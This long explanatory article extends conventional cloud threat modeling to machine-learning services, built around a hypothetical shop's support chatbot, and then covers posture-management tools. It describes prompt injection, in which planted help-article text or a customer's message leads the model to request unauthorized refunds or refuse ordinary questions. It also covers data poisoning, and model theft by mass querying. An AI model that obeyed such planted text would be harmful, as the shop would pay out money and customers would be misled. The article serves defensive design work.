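# Extending a conventional threat model to AI systems: cloud posture, misconfiguration and denial of service in machine-learning services

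## Threat models, cloud configuration and denial of service before AI

A threat model is a structured account of what is worth protecting in a computer system, where outsiders can reach the system, who might attack it and what harm they could do. Engineers write one to find weaknesses while the design is still easy to change. They first used threat models for ordinary software (operating systems, databases, websites) and kept using them as that software moved to the public cloud, where companies rent computers and storage from providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google. Machine-learning services in those clouds depend on the same storage, networks and access rules as any other web service, so their threat models should start with the older methods.

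### What goes into a threat model

The first part of a threat model is a list of assets, the things of value that need protection. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* lists passwords and credit-card data as assets, along with rented computing capacity, customer trust and the system's availability. An online shop's list would include customer addresses, the order database, the keys to its payment account and its ability to take orders.

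The engineers next draw a data-flow diagram, with a shape for each component and an arrow for each movement of data. In the shop's diagram, a customer's browser sends requests to a web server, which reads and writes an order database and passes charges to a payment company. The engineers then add trust boundaries, usually as dashed red lines, to mark where data or control passes between parties that trust each other to different degrees. One lies between the browser and the web server, because anyone on the internet can send the server anything. Requests that cross a trust boundary often need authentication, which checks who is asking, and authorization, which checks whether they are allowed to do what they ask. The receiving side may also have to treat incoming data as hostile until it has checked the data. Trust boundaries also exist inside a single machine, for instance between two programs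 that should not be able to read each other's memory.

A threat model also describes the attacker by goal, knowledge and capability. A competitor may want the shop offline, know only its public pages, and be able to send traffic from a few thousand hijacked computers. A former employee may want the customer list, know how the database works, and have a password that still works. A shop can be well defended against the competitor but not against the former employee, so its security can only be judged against a specified attacker. Microsoft therefore wants each written threat to state the actor, preconditions, action and consequences. In the second example, the actor is the former employee, the precondition is an account that is still active, the action is logging in and copying the customer table, and the consequence is that every customer's address leaks.

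The terms "threat", "vulnerability" and "attack" have narrow meanings in threat modeling. *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999), a memo to Microsoft's product teams, defined a threat as any potential occurrence, malicious or not, with an undesirable effect on the system's resources. A vulnerability is the characteristic that makes the threat possible, and an attack is what an intruder does to exploit it. If an intruder logs in through a forgotten account and leaks a customer list, the leak is the threat, the forgotten account is the vulnerability, and the login is the attack.

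The same memo introduced STRIDE, a checklist of six threat classes that is still in use. Microsoft has taught it by pairing each threat with the security property it breaks. The examples below apply the six classes to the shop.

| Class | Property it breaks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Someone logs in with another customer's stolen password |
| Tampering | Integrity | An intruder changes prices in the database |
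| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | A customer denies receiving a parcel, and the shop has no signed receipt |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | One customer can open another customer's invoice |
| Denial of service | Availability | The web server stops answering genuine customers |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorization | An ordinary account gains an administrator's powers |

To apply STRIDE, a team goes through every element of the diagram and asks which of the six types of threat could occur there. This is thorough but can be tedious. In *Threat modeling a machine learning system*, the security blog Embrace The Red ran Microsoft's free modeling tool on a small image-recognition service, and the tool generated 96 threats, many of them repetitive. Microsoft warns that the checklist does not replace thinking like an attacker, which mostly means identifying the design's unspoken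 assumptions, such as the belief that everyone who has logged in means well, and asking what happens if they are false.

An alternative to STRIDE is to start from selected data within a system and model the attack and defense sides for that data, as Souppaya and Scarfone (2016) do in *Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling*. They wrote the guide, still a draft, for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). As of January 2025, NIST still planned to finalize it.

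Teams typically build a threat model once, at design time, and it goes out of date as the system changes. This matters more in the cloud, where one changed setting can move a trust boundary without anyone touching the code. To address this, Pecka, Ben Othmane and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Automated Threat Modeling of Cloud-Based Systems Through Extracting Software Architecture from Configuration*, try to rebuild the threat model's diagram continuously from the running system.

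### Shared responsibility and misconfiguration

A company that rents its computers also shares the work of securing them. AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* puts the split in two prepositions: the provider answers for security "of" the cloud, the customer for security "in" it. AWS guards the buildings, the hardware and the software that divides one physical machine among several customers. Where the customer's part begins depends on what it rents. NSA's *Uphold the Cloud Shared Responsibility Model* (2024), guidance from the US National Security Agency, distinguishes these service models:

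- With infrastructure as a service, the customer rents bare virtual machines and must look after the operating system, the applications and the network rules.
- With platform as a service, the provider also runs the operating system and the platform software, and the customer brings its own code and configures the service.
- With software as a service, the customer uses a finished product such as email, and is left mainly with its data, its settings and the question of who gets an account.

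The customer is always responsible for its data and access rules. According to the NSA, customers often assume that the provider's duty to protect their data is broader than it is. Cloud platforms carry out customers' instructions automatically, and nobody at the provider checks whether the customer intended them.

A misconfiguration is a setting that works as designed but leaves a system open in a way its owner did not intend. *The Common Configuration Scoring System (CCSS)* (Scarfone and Mell, 2010) describes a software flaw, by contrast, as an unintended error in the design or coding of a program. The vendor has to repair a flaw in the code, whereas the system's owner has to correct a misconfiguration by changing the setting. NIST generally counts both as vulnerabilities, but one of its testing programs reserves that word for flaws, according to the *misconfiguration* entry in NIST's glossary.

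Scarfone and Mell also explain why misconfigurations never go away. A vendor can remove a flaw because it benefits no one, but a setting usually trades one benefit against another. Their example is the number of wrong passwords a system accepts before it locks an account. A limit of one protects best against password guessing, but it locks out every customer who mistypes once. It also exposes the system to denial of service, because an attacker can lock out every user by entering one wrong password per account.

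The standard example of a cloud misconfiguration is the public storage bucket. A bucket is a named container for files in a cloud storage service such as Amazon's S3, and its owner decides who can read it. Suppose the shop keeps product photographs in one bucket and customer invoices in another. The photographs have to be public because every visitor's browser loads them. If an employee gives the invoice bucket the same permission, perhaps by copying the settings across, anyone on the internet who finds the address can download the invoices, even though the storage service is working as designed. Amazon has since made this mistake harder to make. According to AWS's *ACCT.08*, a guidance page on private buckets, every bucket created since April 28, 2023 blocks public access by default. Older buckets don't have this default, and an owner can still turn the block off.

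A large company may have thousands of buckets, machines and accounts, and employees change them daily. Cloud security posture management (CSPM) continuously inventories these resources and checks their settings against rules. Microsoft's tool, described in *Cloud security posture management (CSPM)*, also issues recommendations when a customer's resources fall short of security standards. The rule relevant to the invoices, in AWS's *Security Hub CSPM controls for Amazon S3*, fails any bucket that permits public reading, and AWS rates the finding "critical".

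It would also fail the photograph bucket. AWS concedes that some buckets have to be public, though it calls such cases rare, and a related rule accepts a list of known public buckets. Whether a setting is a misconfiguration depends on what the owner intended, which the settings do not record. A CSPM tool therefore produces a list of possible misconfigurations that someone who knows the business must still review. The list is still worth having, since NSA's *Top Ten Cloud Security Mitigation Strategies* attributes many cloud breaches to misconfigurations by customers.

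### Three ways to deny a service

Denial of service is a single category in STRIDE, but it covers attacks that work quite differently. Kohnfelder and Garg defined it as making a system temporarily unavailable or unusable, whether by crashing it or by using up its processing time, memory or storage. The main kinds differ in how many resources the attacker needs to do a given amount of damage.

Flooding is a crude form of denial of service in which the attacker sends more traffic than the target can handle, usually from many hijacked machines at once so that the target cannot just block one address. One old variant, the SYN flood, abuses the opening handshake of an internet connection. The server reserves a little memory for each connection request and waits for a reply that never comes, until it has no room left for genuine requests. Each junk request uses about as much of the server's resources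 as a genuine one, so the attacker has to send a large number of them. Defenders respond with filters, spare capacity and limits on how much any one sender may request.

An attacker can also deny service with few requests by making each one slow to process. Many programs are fast on typical inputs but very slow on rare ones, which someone who knows the algorithm can construct. One example is the hash table, which nearly all web software uses to store named values. It computes a slot number from each name, spreading the names evenly so that the program can find any of them in roughly one step. Storing *n* names then takes about *n* steps. But if an attacker picks names that all fall into the same slot, the program must compare each new name with every earlier one, which adds up to *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons. An ordinary web form submission of about a hundred kilobytes can hold 10,000 names,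 enough to force about 50 million comparisons instead of 10,000 steps. A traffic filter that counts requests would not detect this attack. The usual defense is to mix a secret random number into the slot calculation, so that outsiders cannot predict which names collide.

The third kind leaves the service running and drives up the owner's bill. Cloud providers charge by use, and many services add machines automatically when traffic rises. This helps the service stay up during a flood of requests, but the owner pays for the attacker's traffic. Suppose a provider charges nine cents for each gigabyte that leaves its network. A script that downloads a 100-megabyte product video 100,000 times moves 10,000 gigabytes and adds $900 to the bill, and it can run again the next day. Security engineers call this denial of wallet. It does not fit the 1999 definition neatly, because customers notice nothing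 at first. The service becomes unavailable only when the money runs out, or when a spending cap or a worried owner shuts it off.

Kohnfelder and Garg called denial of service one of the hardest classes of threat to address. They thought it reasonable in many cases to leave it unaddressed, provided the team had identified the risk and could give its reasons. They also listed weak policies among the causes, such as a configuration that lets one process take all the processor time. A missing limit is therefore a configuration problem as well as an availability problem, and a posture tool can check for it.

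### The parts of a machine-learning service

A machine-learning service begins with data, such as labeled photographs, past customer conversations, or a large share of the text on the web. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit that data. Engineers keep the resulting files, often many gigabytes in size, in a storage bucket or a model registry (a catalog of model versions). A model server, such as the open-source programs Ollama and vLLM, loads the weights into memory and performs inference, which means running the trained model on new inputs to get outputs. The server accepts requests at a network address called an endpoint, and an application in front of the endpoint turns the outputs into something a person can use.

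Most of a machine-learning system looks familiar on a data-flow diagram. Pecka and colleagues built a test system of eight components, which included a training-data store, a model registry and an inference service alongside a code repository, a build server and a database. Their method turns each security zone into a trust boundary, classifies each component as a process, data store or outside party, and flags every flow that crosses a boundary. It has no separate procedure for the machine-learning parts. Some of the faults they planted were also familiar. On AWS, these included a publicly readable storage bucket of models and a build server with permission to write to the training data.

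AI systems differ in what their data stores contain. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) includes training data and the machines that hold it in the threat model, because anyone who can alter the data can alter what the model learns. The blogger at Embrace The Red listed the training images, the stored model, the public interface and the access keys as assets of the image service, and could place most threats to them in STRIDE, but attacks that only query the model with doctored images were a poor fit.

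### The support assistant

Suppose the online shop now adds a customer-service chatbot, the support assistant. It consists of a chat application, a document store with help articles and return policies, a language model, and a refund tool that can pay customers back. The shop hosts all of it in a public cloud and runs the model on its own model server, on rented machines with graphics processors (GPUs). It could instead rent the model from an outside provider and access it with a secret key. It would then usually pay per token, the unit of text (a word or part of one) that a language model reads and writes.

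A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The message travels over the internet to the chat application, which checks the customer's login and looks up the order. The application searches the document store for passages on damaged goods, joins them to the message and the earlier conversation, and sends it all to the model's endpoint. The model server returns an answer one token at a time. If the answer contains a request for a refund, the application passes that request to the refund tool, which instructs the payment company to issue it. The customer sees a reply, and the application writes the exchange to a log.

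The outermost trust boundary, which every website has, lies between the customer and the chat application. A second surrounds the document store, since anyone who can edit a help article can add text to the model's input. A third surrounds the model server, which only the chat application should be able to reach. A fourth lies between the model and the refund tool, where generated text triggers a payment. Engineers also create traffic that customers never see. They upload new articles, copy weights from a bucket to the model server, and may later train the model further on logged conversations, so a stranger's message can become training data.

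## Redrawing the threat model around a machine-learning model

When the shop's engineers add the support assistant, they can extend the threat model they already have. They list the assets that came with the language model, draw the new trust boundaries, and go through the six STRIDE classes again for each new element of the diagram. They then sort the threats they find into three groups: old threats aimed at new assets, old threats that the model makes worse, and threats with no conventional counterpart. This helps them decide whether a defense they already use will work, whether it needs changing, or whether a new one has to be invented.

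### The new assets

The support assistant adds five assets to the shop's list:

- The training data consists of logged conversations, if the shop trains the model further on them. They contain names, addresses and complaints, so the shop has to keep them confidential as well as guard them against alteration.
- The weights are the model itself. Anyone who copies them can run the model, and anyone who replaces them controls what the assistant tells customers. If the shop downloaded a free model, a thief gains little by copying it, but a swapped file would do as much harm as ever.
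- The system prompt is the standing text that the application puts in front of every customer's message, with instructions such as the refund policy. Customers can often coax a model into revealing it, so the shop should protect it against changes and keep no secrets in it.
- The retrieved documents are the help articles. Most are on the shop's website anyway, so a leak would do little damage. An unauthorized edit matters more than before, because the model now acts on what the articles contain.
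- The inference budget is the amount of model use that the shop can afford. On its own model server this is GPU time and memory, and with a rented model it is money.

Microsoft's general guidance already counted rented computing capacity as an asset. On an ordinary website, most page views cost about the same, so the owner can estimate the bill from the number of visitors. That estimate is much less reliable for the support assistant, because customers choose how much text they send and largely determine how much the model writes back.

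### The new trust boundaries

The diagram already has boundaries around the document store and the model server, and at the customer's browser and the refund tool. Training adds another where logged conversations enter the training data. Marshall and colleagues advised Microsoft's teams to assume that an attacker has already compromised both the training data and its supplier, and to ask how they would notice. They called data poisoning, which means planting harmful examples in training data, the greatest security threat in machine learning at the time. Their reasons were that there were no standard ways to detect it and that many teams trained on public data nobody had checked.

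The other new boundary lies inside the model's input, where the application joins the system prompt, the help articles and the customer's message into one text. Web developers once had a similar problem with databases. If a web server pastes the text from an order-number field into a database command, a customer who types part of a command there may get the database to run it. This attack is called SQL injection. Developers solved it with parameterized queries, in which the server sends the command with a blank in it and sends the customer's text separately, so the database never runs that text as a command.

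Respan (2026), a company that sells testing tools for AI applications, points out that instructions, messages and documents reach a language model as one stream of tokens, with no enforced boundary between them. A customer, or the author of a help article, can therefore write something that the model treats as an instruction. Security engineers use the term "prompt injection" for input that changes a model's behavior in a way the developer did not intend.

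The engineers can draw this boundary on the diagram, but no component enforces it, so they have to add the enforcement later, where the model's output reaches the refund tool. Whatever text led to the refund request, ordinary code in the tool can check that the order belongs to the logged-in customer, that the shop has not already refunded it, and that the amount is no higher than the price.

### Rereading the six classes

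Once the engineers have mapped the assets and boundaries, they go through STRIDE again. The table gives examples for the support assistant. A dash means that no clear example comes to mind, though one may exist.

| Class | Old threat, new asset | Old threat made worse | No conventional counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | A stranger uses the shop's stolen key to a rented model | A passage in a help article poses as an instruction from the shop, and the model cannot check who wrote it | – |
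| Tampering | An intruder replaces the weights in their storage bucket | One edited help article changes the answers to everyone who asks about that topic | Customers' messages, reused as training data, shift the model's later behavior |
| Repudiation | The shop has no record of which model version gave a disputed answer | The log shows a refund request but not which passage led the model to write it | – |
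| Information disclosure | The logged conversations sit in a public bucket | The document search finds an internal article, and the model quotes it to a customer | The model repeats a customer's address that it learned in training |
| Denial of service | A flood of messages occupies all the GPUs | A few customers ask for very long answers and slow the assistant for everyone | A planted passage leads the model to refuse ordinary questions while every server runs normally |
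| Elevation of privilege | An account for editing help articles can also change the refund tool's settings | A customer's message persuades the model to request a refund that the customer could not order directly | – |

The shop already knows how to handle most threats to new assets. It can make the bucket private, replace the stolen key and reduce the employee's account permissions, and a posture tool can check many of these settings.

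Where the model makes an old threat worse, the familiar defense usually covers only part of it. The hash-table attack also got a great deal of work out of one request, but developers could fix it because no genuine customer submits 10,000 colliding names. Requests for long answers are harder to block because genuine customers make them too. Suppose two customers each send ten messages in an hour, and one gets 100-token replies while the other gets 4,000-token replies. Both count the same toward a limit on messages, although the model has written 1,000 tokens for one and 40,000 for the other. Operators also have to watch more than length, because researchers have built sponge examples, which are inputs designed to make a model use as much time or energy as possible.

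The refund in the last row is an example of an old problem called the confused deputy, in which someone tricks a program into using special powers that they lack themselves. The assistant is easier to trick than a conventional refund page because it accepts any sentence in any language. The conventional page accepts only an order number and a reason from a menu, and its developers can list everything it might do with them.

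Even if the shop locks or deletes the bucket of conversations, the model may still produce the address it learned in training, because training has left a trace of the address in the weights. No access rule covers this trace, since the model writes its answer without opening a stored record. The shop would have to keep the address out of the training data or retrain the model without it.

Some of the placements are debatable. A conventional website can also run normally and be useless if someone empties its product database, so the planted passage could arguably move one column to the left. The table also has no row for one of the assistant's most likely failures, a wrong answer given when no one has attacked the system and every component has worked as designed. For example, a customer asks how long she has to return a kettle, and the model confidently replies sixty days when the policy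 is thirty. Kohnfelder and Garg's definition of a threat would include this because it covers accidents as well as malice, but none of their six classes describes it.

### Methods written for machine learning

In 2019, Marshall and colleagues started from known attacks on machine-learning models, mostly classifiers, and matched most of them to a "traditional parallel" in conventional security and a severity. They compare altering an input so that the model gives it a label of the attacker's choice to remote elevation of privilege, and rate it critical on the grounds that the attacker now controls the model. If the alteration only makes the model wrong at random, they call it a temporary denial of service and rate it one step lower, as "important". They also classify poisoning that ruins a whole data set as denial of service.

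Those last two pairings stretch the term, because the model still answers every request. They make sense if availability means that users can get useful answers, not just that the server responds. In another of their examples, which is closer to the usual meaning, trolls use a word so abusively that the system learns to ban it and then shuts out genuine users whose names match.

Some attacks on machine-learning models are hard to match to conventional ones. In a membership inference attack, an attacker uses a model's answers to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If the model was trained only on patients with one disease, learning that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis. Marshall and colleagues gave this attack no security severity and passed it to Microsoft's privacy process.

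A later method called STRIDE-AI starts from assets instead of attacks. It borrows from failure mode and effects analysis, which engineers developed for the military and later applied to aerospace and car manufacturing. The team first writes down what each asset is for and what it needs from other assets, then works out how the asset could fail and what would follow. It then matches the failures to STRIDE classes, using definitions of the security properties adapted to machine learning. A severe failure sets a minimum severity for the threats matched to it. The method's designers tried it on the data and models of a real system from TOREADOR, a European research project.

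The shop's document store supplies passages that answer the customer's question, and it needs current articles to do this. If an article is out of date, the store fails and the assistant promises a refund the shop doesn't give. If someone caused this deliberately, the threat is tampering. Because the team asks how things fail before it asks who might want them to, the analysis also finds the kettle mistake, which STRIDE alone would miss. It requires a good deal of paperwork for every asset.

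NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025 edition) is a reference taxonomy of attacks. It separates predictive systems, which classify or estimate, from generative ones, which produce text or images, and sorts attacks by the stage at which the attacker acts and by the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. The goals are to disrupt a system's availability, corrupt its output or extract private information. Generative systems have a fourth, misuse, which is getting a model to help with something its developer meant to prevent. Inputs that waste energy or time count as attacks on availability. An engineer can use the taxonomy to check whether the team has overlooked a known attack, but it doesn't show where the shop's trust boundaries lie.

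MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, maintains a catalog called ATLAS, modeled on its older ATT&CK catalog of intruders' methods. ATLAS lists an intruder's aims at each stage of an attack, the techniques for achieving them, and case studies from real incidents and security tests. Many of the stages, such as getting in and carrying data out, are the same as in any break-in. ATLAS adds stages for gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it, and it includes running up the victim's costs in its list of harms. STRIDE is good at finding what can go wrong at one element of a diagram, but ATLAS is more useful for tracing a path through several, such as from a key in a published code file to a rented model and then to the shop's bill.

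### Is a separate method necessary?

Engineers disagree about how much of this is new. Adam Shostack, who wrote a well-known textbook on threat modeling, reviewed Microsoft's documents in *Threat Modeling Thursday* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2020). He welcomed them but was puzzled by the advice to change how one views trust boundaries. In his view, a team that draws its training data on the diagram and marks every boundary already follows that advice.

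Shostack's best example comes from one of the Microsoft documents, which described an attacker who adds noise to an X-ray image so that the model reports a healthy scan as abnormal. The document claimed that this takes no special privileges. Shostack sketched a probable design for such a system, in which the attacker might well get a copy of the image and alter it, but would need permission to write to the clinic's image store to put it back. This is ordinary tampering, which a standard access rule would stop.

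Shostack also objected that Microsoft wrote its guidance largely as review questions, which suggests that a security expert arrives at the end of a project. "Are you training from user-supplied inputs?" is more useful as "Will you be training from user-supplied inputs?", asked while the answer can still change the design. He conceded that analysts using STRIDE would probably not discover the altered X-ray without special training, and he left open whether to fit the new attacks into STRIDE or build a new model for them.

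In *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) found that attackers often use simpler methods than much academic research had assumed. That research assumed attackers who could compute a model's gradient, which shows how much each small change to an input would change the output, and use it to find the most effective alteration. In practice, phishing sites, which imitate a bank or a shop to collect passwords, got past a machine-learning detector with simple changes such as an altered logo. Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that a threat model should cover the whole system around the model and take account of the resources attackers and defenders spend.

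This is good evidence against threat models that consider only mathematical attacks on the model. It is weaker evidence that attackers will ignore weaknesses specific to models, since prompt injection doesn't require gradients either and anyone who can write a persuasive sentence can try it.

*Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) also supports the case for continuity. The researchers started with the 2025 list of the ten main risks of language-model applications from OWASP, a nonprofit whose security lists many companies use as a baseline. They looked up each risk in the Common Weakness Enumeration, MITRE's catalog of the flaws behind security problems in software, and found at least one match for nine of the ten. The table below lists these matches with the risks' ranks in OWASP's 2025 and 2026 lists, in the 2026 order reported by SC Media.

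| Risk | 2025 rank | 2026 rank | Matching weaknesses, after Singh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | Script, database and command injection, plus an entry specific to language models |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | Exposure of sensitive information |
| Excessive agency (a model with more tools or permissions than it needs) | 6 | 3 | Missing authorization or authentication |
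| Supply chain | 3 | 4 | Code from untrusted sources, downloads without integrity checks |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 | Poor checks on the authenticity of data |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 | Uncontrolled resource use, excessive repetition |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | None |
| Hidden context exposure (in 2025, system prompt leakage) | 7 | 8 | Exposure of sensitive information |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses (flaws in searching text by meaning) | 8 | 9 | Differences in response or timing that reveal information |
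| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 | Unsafe encoding or unpacking of data |

Nine matches out of ten support the view that AI security is ordinary security with new assets, but less strongly than they appear to, because a match can be loose. The weakness behind prompt injection resembles the one behind SQL injection, but the remedy for SQL injection, the parameterized query, is still unavailable for prompts. The catalog also covers prompt injection partly because it now has an entry for language models, so this match reflects an addition to the catalog as well as any fit with its older entries.

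Separating the task of finding a threat from that of containing it resolves much of the disagreement. Finding the address in the weights, or the instruction in a help article, takes some knowledge of how models work, but containing the damage often doesn't. In an interview with ReversingLabs, Dave Hayes of the software company FusionAuth described what a fooled model may do as a question of permissions, which can follow fixed rules even when the model doesn't. Larry Maccherone, the founder of Lumenize, disagreed in the same article. He argued that a reviewer can inspect conventional software before its release, but an agent (a language model that acts in steps by calling tools) produces its behavior anew each time it runs. He would put more effort into noticing failures quickly and correcting them. Hayes's approach seems clearly right for the refund tool, because the shop can write down in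 advance which refunds are acceptable. Maccherone has a point about the answers to questions about kettles, because the shop has no such rule for which answers are correct.

### What the incident record adds

Until 2026, OWASP ranked its ten risks only by practitioners' judgment. For the August 2026 edition, the project tested that judgment against real incidents (OWASP, 2026). According to ReversingLabs, it collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Automatic classifiers sorted the 6,639 records that had enough detail. The practitioners' vote made up three-quarters of each risk's score and the incidents one-quarter. The project's leaders gave the vote more weight so that one year of noisy data could not overturn the judgment of hundreds of people, though a large gap between the two could still move a risk up or down.

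Sensitive information disclosure ranked near the top in both the vote and the record. The two also matched on excessive agency, which rose from sixth place to third. Two other risks ranked very differently, one higher in the vote and the other higher in the record.

Practitioners rank prompt injection first, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that companies work hard to stop prompt injection, so few successful attacks reach a public database. This may be true, but the incident counts can't confirm it, because they would look the same if practitioners had overestimated the risk. The people classifying incidents may also have filed some prompt injections by their results. If an injected instruction makes a model leak customer records,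 for example, they could reasonably file the report under information disclosure. Telling these explanations apart would require counts of both failed and successful attempts, which companies rarely publish.

Misinformation, by contrast, ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident data, the widest gap on the list according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). Invicti suggests that many teams still judge the risk by how people used language models in the past. Other software now acts on a model's answers, so the mistake about the kettle could trigger a refund or put a wrong date in an order system.

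Misinformation is also the only risk for which Singh and colleagues found no conventional weakness, so it is the best evidence in the list for the view that AI needs its own method. People trained to look for intruders and software flaws seem to have overlooked a failure that involves neither. The evidence is limited, though, because a database of harms caused by AI will contain many false statements by AI systems, and a count of incidents doesn't measure how much damage each one did.

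OWASP's advice still leans toward conventional security. It tells developers to stop trying to build a model that nobody can fool, and to design the surrounding system so that "nothing important breaks" when someone does. Steve Wilson, who co-chairs the project, no longer believes that developers can largely avoid prompt injection by taking enough care, though he told ReversingLabs that it had at first seemed comparable to SQL injection in this respect. OWASP therefore treats the weakness as new and permanent, and recommends limits on tools and permissions that were already familiar to engineers in 1999.

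### From "model denial of service" to "unbounded consumption"

OWASP's 2023 list of risks ranked "model denial of service" fourth and "model theft" tenth. The 2025 edition merged them into "unbounded consumption", which it ranked last. *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* defines the risk as an application that lets users run excessive and uncontrolled inference, which can lead to outages, slower service, financial loss and theft of the model.

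OWASP groups model theft with outages and denial-of-wallet attacks because all three have the same cause: nothing effectively limits how much inference a user can run. To steal a model, an attacker sends it a very large number of questions, records the answers, and trains another model to imitate them. Under STRIDE, this theft would count as information disclosure and an outage as denial of service, but the ruinous bill from a denial-of-wallet attack has no obvious place. Limiting each user's inference reduces all three risks, although an attacker who steals a model slowly can stay below the limit.

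In the 2026 edition, unbounded consumption rose to sixth. Invicti attributes the rise to a new emphasis on how an attacker who spends almost nothing can make the victim spend a great deal. Several newer model features widen that gap, including long intermediate reasoning, image and audio processing, and tool calls. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that one user request can set off dozens or hundreds of operations, including retries of failed steps. An agent stuck in a loop can also exhaust a budget without any attacker.

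OWASP widened the entry as well as moving it, and most of the score still comes from a vote, so the higher rank doesn't show that such attacks became more common. The change does give the shop's engineers a better way to write down the threat. In the form that Microsoft recommends, the actor is anyone with a customer account, and the precondition is that the chat application limits messages per minute but not tokens or spending. The action is to send long and demanding requests at the permitted rate. The consequence is a slow assistant if the shop runs its own model server, or a large bill if it rents the model. The attacker breaks none of the shop's rules, but the engineers can check for the missing limits before anyone uses the application.

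## Checking the configuration of an AI service

A posture tool can automatically check for missing limits, open networks and excessive permissions. It lists a company's cloud resources, compares their settings with rules, combines the results to find routes an attacker could take, and ranks the fixes. AI security posture management (AI-SPM) extends this practice to models, training data, model endpoints and agents. *AI Security Posture Management (AI-SPM)* says the term came from Wiz, the security company that published the guide and sells this kind of tool.

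### Listing the resources

The tool is given read access to the company's cloud accounts. It queries the provider for every machine, bucket, database and user account, and produces an inventory. For an AI service, the inventory must also include the models, datasets, agents and notebooks (web pages in which data scientists write and run code). Vendors call this extended list an AI bill of materials.

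Rented AI services are easy to list because the provider keeps a record of them. Microsoft's *AI security posture management* describes a posture tool, Defender for Cloud, that automatically finds uses of Azure OpenAI Service, Azure Machine Learning and Amazon Bedrock, through which AWS rents out models. A post on Microsoft's community site also lists Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building AI applications and agents, and preview support for Google's Vertex AI.

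The support assistant is harder to find because the shop installed the model server itself. The cloud provider's records show only a rented machine with a GPU. The tool can detect the language model only by inspecting the machine's disk or the software packages that the shop deploys on it.

Some companies do not know that they run a model. Wiz's *State of AI in the Cloud 2026* (2026), a survey of cloud environments, mostly those of Wiz's own customers, found self-hosted models at 63% of organizations. Among those, 18% had only models that came bundled with other companies' software. These organizations make up about one in nine overall, and an inventory based on what employees remember installing would probably miss their models.

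### Reading the settings

For each resource in the inventory, the tool reads the current settings from the provider's management interface and stores them as names and values, such as "public access: on". It doesn't need to send the model any messages. The table lists settings worth checking in an AI service. A vector store, in the fourth row, is a database that lets an application search passages by meaning.

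| Component | Setting to read | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Notebook | Public address, administrator access, attached account | An intruder runs code with the data scientist's permissions |
| Training bucket | Who can read and who can write | Someone copies the data or plants examples in it |
| Model registry | Login requirement, version history | Someone replaces a model, and the shop cannot tell when |
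| Vector store | Which users can search which documents | A customer's question brings up an internal document |
| Model endpoint | Permitted networks, type of login | Strangers use the model at the shop's expense |

Although the components are unfamiliar, these are standard settings, and the usual mistakes in them can do a lot of damage. Wiz reports that Microsoft's AI researchers exposed 38 terabytes of sensitive data through one misconfigured access token for a storage account.

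Other settings exist only because the service contains a language model. A content filter screens the model's inputs and outputs, and a developer can turn it off. Prompt logging stores customers' messages and the model's answers. A token quota limits how much text a user can send or receive in a given period. Tool permissions determine which tools an agent can call and whether a person has to approve the call first.

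Some settings, such as prompt logging, are not always safer when turned on. On Bedrock, prompt logging can collect the full text of every request and response, which investigators need after an attack. It also creates another store of private conversations, so an organization that turns it on has to protect the log too.

Defaults matter because many owners never change them. New AWS storage buckets are now private by default, but Azure AI services accept connections from all networks by default, according to Microsoft's training unit *Implement network security*. For each security feature, Microsoft's *Azure security baseline for Azure AI Foundry* records whether the service supports it, whether it is on by default, and who has to configure it. It lists the option to disable public access as supported, off by default and the customer's responsibility to configure.

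### Applying a rule

A rule takes the stored settings of one resource and returns a verdict. The rule below concerns tool permissions and resembles a Microsoft rule that requires human approval of tool actions when an agent is susceptible to instructions hidden in the material it reads.

```
for each agent in the inventory:
    if the agent reads text written by outsiders:
        for each tool the agent can call:
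            if the tool only reads data:
                report PASS
            else if the approval setting is missing:
                report UNKNOWN
            else if a person must approve every action:
                report PASS
            else:
                report FAIL, severity HIGH
```

The support assistant reads customers' messages, so the rule then checks the assistant's tools. The document search tool passes because it only reads data. The refund tool fails with high severity because it pays out money and its approval setting is "none".

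The finding is accurate but incomplete, because the rule covers only settings and the refund tool's code may already check each request against the order. The shop could require an employee to approve each refund, which would end instant refunds, or record an exception with a reason. If it required approval only for refunds above $50, the tool would still fail the check until someone rewrote the rule to allow a threshold.

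A missing inventory entry is more dangerous than a false alarm. If the support assistant is not on the list, the loop never checks it, and the report shows no failure. On a platform such as Foundry, developers declare an agent's tools as settings. But the shop wrote the connection to the refund tool into its own chat application, so an engineer may have to register the assistant and its tools by hand.

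### Joining findings into an attack path

A rule usually checks one resource at a time, but an intruder may use several weak settings one after another. Posture tools therefore combine the inventory, the findings, and information about permissions and network connections into a graph of how resources are connected. They use this graph to list attack paths, each running from a place an outsider can reach to something valuable.

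According to Microsoft's documentation, the search algorithm looks for an entry point that an outsider could exploit, then for possible next steps, such as an account attached to the first machine that has permissions on a second. It continues until it reaches a critical target, such as a database of sensitive records. The product also tests whether the entry point is reachable from outside, which removes some false alarms.

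AI adds new lines to this graph, such as the one from a document store to the model that reads it. If an agent can query a customer database, anyone who can talk to the agent may be able to extract records from the database. Microsoft (2026) gives the example of a path from an internet-facing interface, through an agent, to sensitive data that the company supplied to the agent. Paths can also cross cloud providers. In another example from Microsoft, a vulnerable machine in Azure has access to an Amazon account where Bedrock is active.

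Suppose the shop had rented its model through Azure and kept its help articles in an Azure storage account. The posture tool reports three findings, all of low severity in Microsoft's lists:

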